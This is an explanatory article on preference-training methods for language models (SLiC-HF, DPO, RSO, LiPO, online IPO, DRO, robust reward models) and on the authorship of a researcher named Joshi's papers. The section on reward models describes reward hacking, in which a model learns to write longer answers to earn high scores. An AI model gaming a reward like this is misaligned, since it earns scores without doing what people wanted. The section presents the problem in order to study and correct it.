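Direct preference optimization (DPO), another simple alternative to PPO, appeared in 2023 and became much more widely used than SLiC-HF. It also learns from pairs of answers, but it measures how far the probability of each answer has moved from its value in the SFT model. Its loss has no fixed margin, so the influence of a pair fades gradually instead of stopping. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) found that SLiC-HF and DPO are not algebraically equivalent.

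SLiC-HF is now mostly a baseline for newer methods. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists SLiC among the standard methods for learning from a fixed set of preferences. It usually does worse than DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compare the two methods on general chat tasks. In the benchmarks below, a language model judges the answers against a fixed competitor's, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length.

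| Test | SFT | SLiC-HF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B (Pang and colleagues) | 3.7% | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B (Pang and colleagues) | 2.4% | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B (Qu and colleagues) | 6.8% | 10.1% | 19.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Qwen3-8B (Qu and colleagues) | 8.5% | 12.5% | 17.2% |
| Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B (Pang and colleagues) | 3.9% | 14.4% | 20.4% |
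| Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B (Qu and colleagues) | 26.4% | 7.7% | 16.3% |

DPO scores higher than SLiC-HF in every row, but the two Arena-Hard rows show how unstable such scores are. Both teams tested publicly released models from the same earlier study on the same version of the benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, yet preference training helped a great deal in one test and did harm in the other. Qu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their main results for this reason. Tuning also affects the scores. When Qu and colleagues raised one DPO setting from 0.01 to 0.1, DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score on Llama-3-8B fell from 19.2% to 8.7%, below the SLiC-HF score.

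These comparisons are also weak evidence about sample-rank, the version of SLiC-HF that worked best at Google, in which the model learns from its own answers. The compared models learned from UltraFeedback, a fixed collection of answers rated by language models. That setup resembles the direct version, whose summaries kept getting longer.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) offers some evidence that this difference could matter more than the formula. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with 20 variants of DPO, five times each. One variant had a cut-off like the one in SLiC-HF, though it kept DPO's comparison with the SFT model. None of the variants was significantly better than plain DPO, and Li estimates that the choice of loss made a difference of about one percentage point. Letting the model learn from new answers it generated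 during training added about nine points. Sample-rank falls between the two approaches because its answers come from the model itself but are all generated before preference training starts.

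## The later preference papers and the people behind them

After SLiC-HF, Joshi co-wrote eight more papers on preference training between September 2023 and November 2024, all led by other people. Most of them change the training data, using better-chosen pairs, ranked lists, answers the model generates during training, or single answers with a rating.

### DPO and SLiC side by side

Most of these papers build on DPO or compare themselves with it. DPO's score for an answer y compares the model in training with the SFT model:

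s(y) = γ log [P(y) / P_SFT(y)]

P is the current probability of the answer, P_SFT is its probability in the SFT model, and γ is a scaling factor. For a better answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, DPO minimises this loss:

log(1 + e^−(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)))

If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the better answer gains by a factor of four relative to the worse one, and DPO uses only that relative gain. SLiC-HF uses the current probabilities instead, so it ignores a pair that the SFT model already ranked correctly by a wide enough margin.

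Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, showed that both methods train a classifier to tell better answers from worse ones. DPO corresponds to logistic regression and SLiC, with its cut-off, almost exactly to a support vector machine. They then put DPO's scores into SLiC's loss:

max(0, 1 − (s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)))

Later papers by Joshi's co-authors often mean this normalised version when they compare a new method with "SLiC".

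### RSO: choosing better training pairs

The same paper's main proposal is statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO), which concerns the pairs, not the loss. RLHF aims for a model that earns high rewards without moving too far from the SFT model. In theory, the ideal balance is:

P*(y) ∝ P_SFT(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here r is the reward, β sets how cautiously to follow it, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The best training pairs for estimating this ideal model would be ones it had written itself, but nobody has the ideal model to sample from. The original DPO experiments used pairs written by other models, and the sample-rank version of SLiC-HF used pairs from the SFT model. RSO gets closer by filtering:

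1. The SFT model writes 64 answers to a prompt.
2. A ranking model trained on human preferences compares each answer with a baseline answer, which gives a reward.
3. A program accepts each answer with probability e^((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the answers still available. It repeats this until it has eight.
4. The ranking model judges pairs of these eight, and the language model trains on the results.

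With β at 0.5, the value in the main experiments, the method always accepts the best answer. An answer with a reward 0.5 lower has a 37% chance of being accepted, and one with a reward 1 lower has a 14% chance. A β near zero would keep only the top-scoring answers, which is risky if the ranking model is wrong. A very large β would accept almost everything, which is nearly equivalent to sampling directly from the SFT model.

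The table shows how often PaLM 2, a larger Google model, chose the trained model's answer over the reference answer. The trained model had 770 million parameters and was tested on Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue.

| Source of pairs | Summaries, DPO loss | Summaries, original SLiC loss | Dialogue, DPO loss | Dialogue, original SLiC loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human preferences | 67.7% | 60.5% | 24.0% | 15.7% |
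| SFT model | 69.0% | 67.3% | 39.6% | 30.7% |
| RSO | 71.9% | 69.3% | 41.0% | 32.6% |

RSO scored highest with both losses. On dialogue, however, most of the improvement came from using the model's own answers, which SLiC-HF had already done. With the DPO loss, using those answers added about 16 points, and RSO's filter added another 1.4. The normalised SLiC loss did better than the original and came close to DPO when both used RSO pairs (70.8% on summaries and 38.6% on dialogue).

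RSO also chose from 64 candidate answers per prompt, while the SFT rows used only eight. When Liu and colleagues put all 64 through a knockout tournament like the one in SLiC-HF, the score on summaries was 71.1%, close to RSO's 71.9%. The larger pool may explain much of RSO's advantage on summaries, although RSO needed only four training pairs per prompt and the tournament produced 63.

Human raters saw a larger difference. Among three systems trained with the DPO loss, they chose RSO's summary as best 48% of the time, standard DPO's 21% and the SFT-sampled version's 10%. On dialogue, the figures were 31%, 15% and 22%, in the same order. With an 11-billion-parameter model, RSO beat DPO in the automatic test by only one point on summaries but by 17 on dialogue.

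The 2025 book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites RSO for its account of how rejection sampling relates to other preference methods. The well-known systems it lists, such as the Llama 2 chat models, used a simpler procedure that kept the answers a reward model scored highest and trained the model to imitate them.

### LiPO: learning from a ranked list

A rater who has read a long prompt can rank several answers for little extra effort. DPO and SLiC can use such a list only by splitting it into pairs, and they treat every pair alike. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with methods long used to train search engines to order their results.

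Their framework, listwise preference optimization, covers many losses. For lists of only two answers, these include DPO and the normalised SLiC. The version they recommend, LiPO-λ, adds up the DPO loss over all pairs in the list but gives each pair a two-part weight.

One part of LiPO-λ's weighting depends on the difference in quality between answers. Suppose three answers have quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and three others have 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. DPO treats the two lists identically because the order is the same. LiPO-λ gives the comparison between the best and worst answers about 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the second.

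The other part depends on where the model currently ranks the two answers. A pair in first and second place counts about 20 times as much as a pair in seventh and eighth place with the same difference in quality. This suits a chatbot, which normally shows the user only one answer.

In the main experiments, the SFT model generated eight answers per prompt, and a ranking model labelled each answer with its average chance of beating the others. DPO and SLiC trained on all the pairs from the same lists, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loss function better than most in this field. With PaLM 2 as the judge, LiPO-λ's dialogue answers beat the reference 47.9% of the time, compared with 44.8% for DPO and 42.1% for SLiC. On Reddit summaries the scores were 68.3%, 67.1% and 67.2%, with differences about as large as the margins of error.

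Human raters again saw a larger difference on summaries, where they chose LiPO-λ 40% of the time, DPO 19% and an existing list version of DPO 16%. On dialogue, they chose LiPO-λ 27% of the time and each of the others 20%.

Liu and colleagues also tested lists ranked by people, the case that had motivated the work. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons with the reference and DPO won 25.5%, but with only 155 test prompts this is a difference of two or three answers. The evidence for LiPO-λ is therefore much stronger for lists labelled by a ranking model. Labelling longer lists this way takes more computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length.

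### New answers and new prompts during training

RSO and LiPO prepare all their data before preference training starts. In online training, the model keeps generating new answers and a preference model evaluates them, so the feedback always applies to the model's current output. This brings back the slow generation during training that SLiC-HF avoids.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, studied an online version of IPO, a method related to DPO. DPO always rewards a wider gap between two answers' scores, while IPO aims for a fixed gap and penalises overshooting. The researchers proved that online IPO is equivalent, on average, to a model playing against itself in a game where the preference model judges the answers and each player is penalised for moving away from the starting model. It settles at a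 Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy.

In a test on news summaries, PaLM 2 preferred online IPO to each of online DPO and online SLiC in 60.8% of comparisons. Online DPO and online SLiC were about even. Because every method in this test was online, it doesn't show whether online training works better than training on fixed data. An appendix compares the two, and online training did much better, but the researchers say that their set-up "favours tremendously online methods" because the starting model could already write good summaries. Li's later experiment with mathematics problems is better evidence for learning from new answers.

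In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained models to solve mathematics problems with Python, using repeated rounds of new answers. The model writes some reasoning and code, reads the program's output and continues. Training compares whole solutions and can score them by whether the final answer is correct, so it needs no human raters. The loss excludes the program's output because the model did not write it. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH collection.

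*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) describes eva, a method in which training produces new prompts as well as new answers. Eva treats training as a game between players with different roles, whereas in earlier self-play methods both players wrote answers. The ICML 2025 version is titled *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*.

### Learning from one answer at a time

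Users of a chatbot seldom compare two answers, but many click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, proposed direct reward optimisation (DRO) for this kind of data. It minimises:

½ [r − V − τ log(P(y) / P_ref(y))]²

Here r is the rating, P_ref is the probability from the starting model, and τ controls how far the model may move from it. V is a second network's estimate of how good an answer to this prompt should be. Training makes an answer more likely if its rating is above V and less likely if its rating is below V. V depends on the prompt because the same rating can be poor for an easy question and good for a hard one.

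DRO's main competitor was KTO, an earlier method for single answers that does not estimate a separate value for each prompt. With PaLM 2 as the judge, DRO beat KTO in 63.4% of comparisons using a 770-million-parameter model and in 57.5% using a 3-billion-parameter one. The training ratings came from UltraFeedback, so DRO was not tested on the real user clicks that motivated it. DRO also needs a second network to estimate the value of each prompt. When one network both generated answers and estimated values, the win rate against the SFT model fell from 76.6% to 55.5%.

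A model may fail every attempt at some tasks, such as difficult programming problems. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that can learn from failures alone. The method raises the probability of good answers and lowers that of bad ones, and it can do either without the other. Learning from failures also requires a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the model keeps the good answers it could already give.

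### Reward models that learn the wrong cue

Many of these methods depend on a reward or ranking model, which can learn to score answers by the wrong feature, such as length. If the preferred answer is the longer one in 80% of training pairs, a reward model can identify the preferred answer 80% of the time by choosing the longer one. A language model trained on its scores then learns to write longer answers. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what people wanted.

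In *RRM* (2024), Liu, Xiong and colleagues trained a "robust reward model" by adding pairs that mix answers from different prompts. For example, if the prompt is about pancakes, a short answer about pancakes should beat a long, neatly formatted answer about tax. If both answers belong to other prompts, the correct label is a tie. Length and formatting don't help with these pairs, so the model has to check whether an answer fits the prompt. The researchers started with 700,000 preferences and kept mainly the extra pairs that were difficult for an ordinary reward model, which brought the total to 2.4 million.

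Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers then used each reward model to label training pairs for DPO. With the robust reward model, the chatbot's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and its answers became about 29% shorter. ODIN, an existing method that corrects only for length, reached 48.3%, so correcting for length alone was enough for most of the improvement.

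Liu and colleagues also present a proof that their extra data removes the influence of irrelevant cues. In practice, the original pairs remain in the training data, and length can still help a model choose between two relevant answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) found the approach effective, but the wider problem of reward hacking remains. *HARVE* (2026) reports severe failures in eight reward models on some of the 13 kinds it tested.

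### Who wrote the papers

With SLiC and SLiC-HF, these make ten papers, and Joshi is not the first author of any of them. The table lists each paper's first author, or every author the paper marks as an equal contributor.

| Paper | First author or equal contributors | Joshi's place |
|---|---|---|
| SLiC (2022) | Yao Zhao | 3rd of 6 |
| SLiC-HF (2023) | Yao Zhao | 2nd of 6 |
| RSO (2023) | Tianqi Liu | 3rd of 7 |
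| LiPO (2024) | Tianqi Liu, Zhen Qin | 6th of 12 |
| Online preference optimisation (2024) | Daniele Calandriello, Daniel Guo | 11th of 13 |
| DRO (2024) | Pierre Richemond, Yunhao Tang, Rémi Munos, Bilal Piot | 15th of 18 |
| Math agents (2024) | Wei Xiong | 8th of 13 |
| RRM (2024) | Tianqi Liu | 6th of 18 |
| Negative feedback (2024) | Abbas Abdolmaleki | 6th of 12 |
| Prompt evolving (2024) | Ziyu Ye | 4th of 8 |

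According to the author lists on dblp and ML Anthology, Joshi has 62 co-authors on these papers. Tianqi Liu appears on eight, Mohammad Saleh on six, Misha Khalman and Bilal Piot on five each, and Yao Zhao and Peter J. Liu on four each.

Joshi's group of co-authors changed in early 2024. Zhao and Peter J. Liu co-wrote the first four papers and none of the later ones. They and Saleh had worked on PEGASUS, a Google summarization model, before Joshi joined the company, so those papers came from an established summarization team. Piot co-wrote five of the six papers after LiPO. Piot, Munos and Calandriello had already worked together on IPO and on Nash learning, the game-based approach behind the online paper, so Joshi was again joining an existing line of research.

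Tianqi Liu is the main link between the groups. The RSO paper lists Liu at Google Research, while most of the other authors, including Joshi, were at Google DeepMind. By February 2024, Liu was also at DeepMind. Xiong, who led the mathematics paper, was an intern from the University of Illinois. DRO also had authors outside Google: Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar of Cohere, the first author of the IPO paper, and Rafael Rafailov of Stanford, the first author of the DPO paper.

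The six most frequent co-authors were all at Google DeepMind when their last paper with Joshi appeared. This was in February 2024 for Zhao and Peter J. Liu, and between September and November 2024 for the other four. Any of them may have left by December 2026.

### What author order can show

In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is often a senior researcher. The order in between is much less informative. Even the first and last positions can mislead. Munos and Piot come last on DRO, but the paper marks them as equal contributors with the first two authors. The order can also change without explanation between versions of a paper, as when Joshi moved from sixth on the preprint about negative feedback to seventh on the conference version.

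None of the eight later papers has a statement of who did what, and none of their notes on equal contribution or correspondence names Joshi. Joshi claims in a CV to have "proposed" some of this research. The author lists are consistent with that claim, since one person can suggest an idea and another can lead the project, but they do not confirm it. The best evidence that Joshi played a substantial part in this research is being listed second on SLiC-HF and third on RSO, both of which had small teams.

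A place near the end of a long author list could reflect anything from advice to months of programming. Joshi and Tianqi Liu were the only SLiC-HF authors on the online and DRO papers. Both papers used T5 models, and the online paper also used the Reddit preference data and compared its method with SLiC. Joshi may therefore have contributed experience with these tools, but this isn't stated in either paper.

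The most recent paper ML Anthology lists under Joshi's name is the ICML 2025 one on evolving prompts. The database omits SLiC-HF and DRO, so it could also be missing newer work, and the lack of later entries does not show that Joshi stopped doing research.
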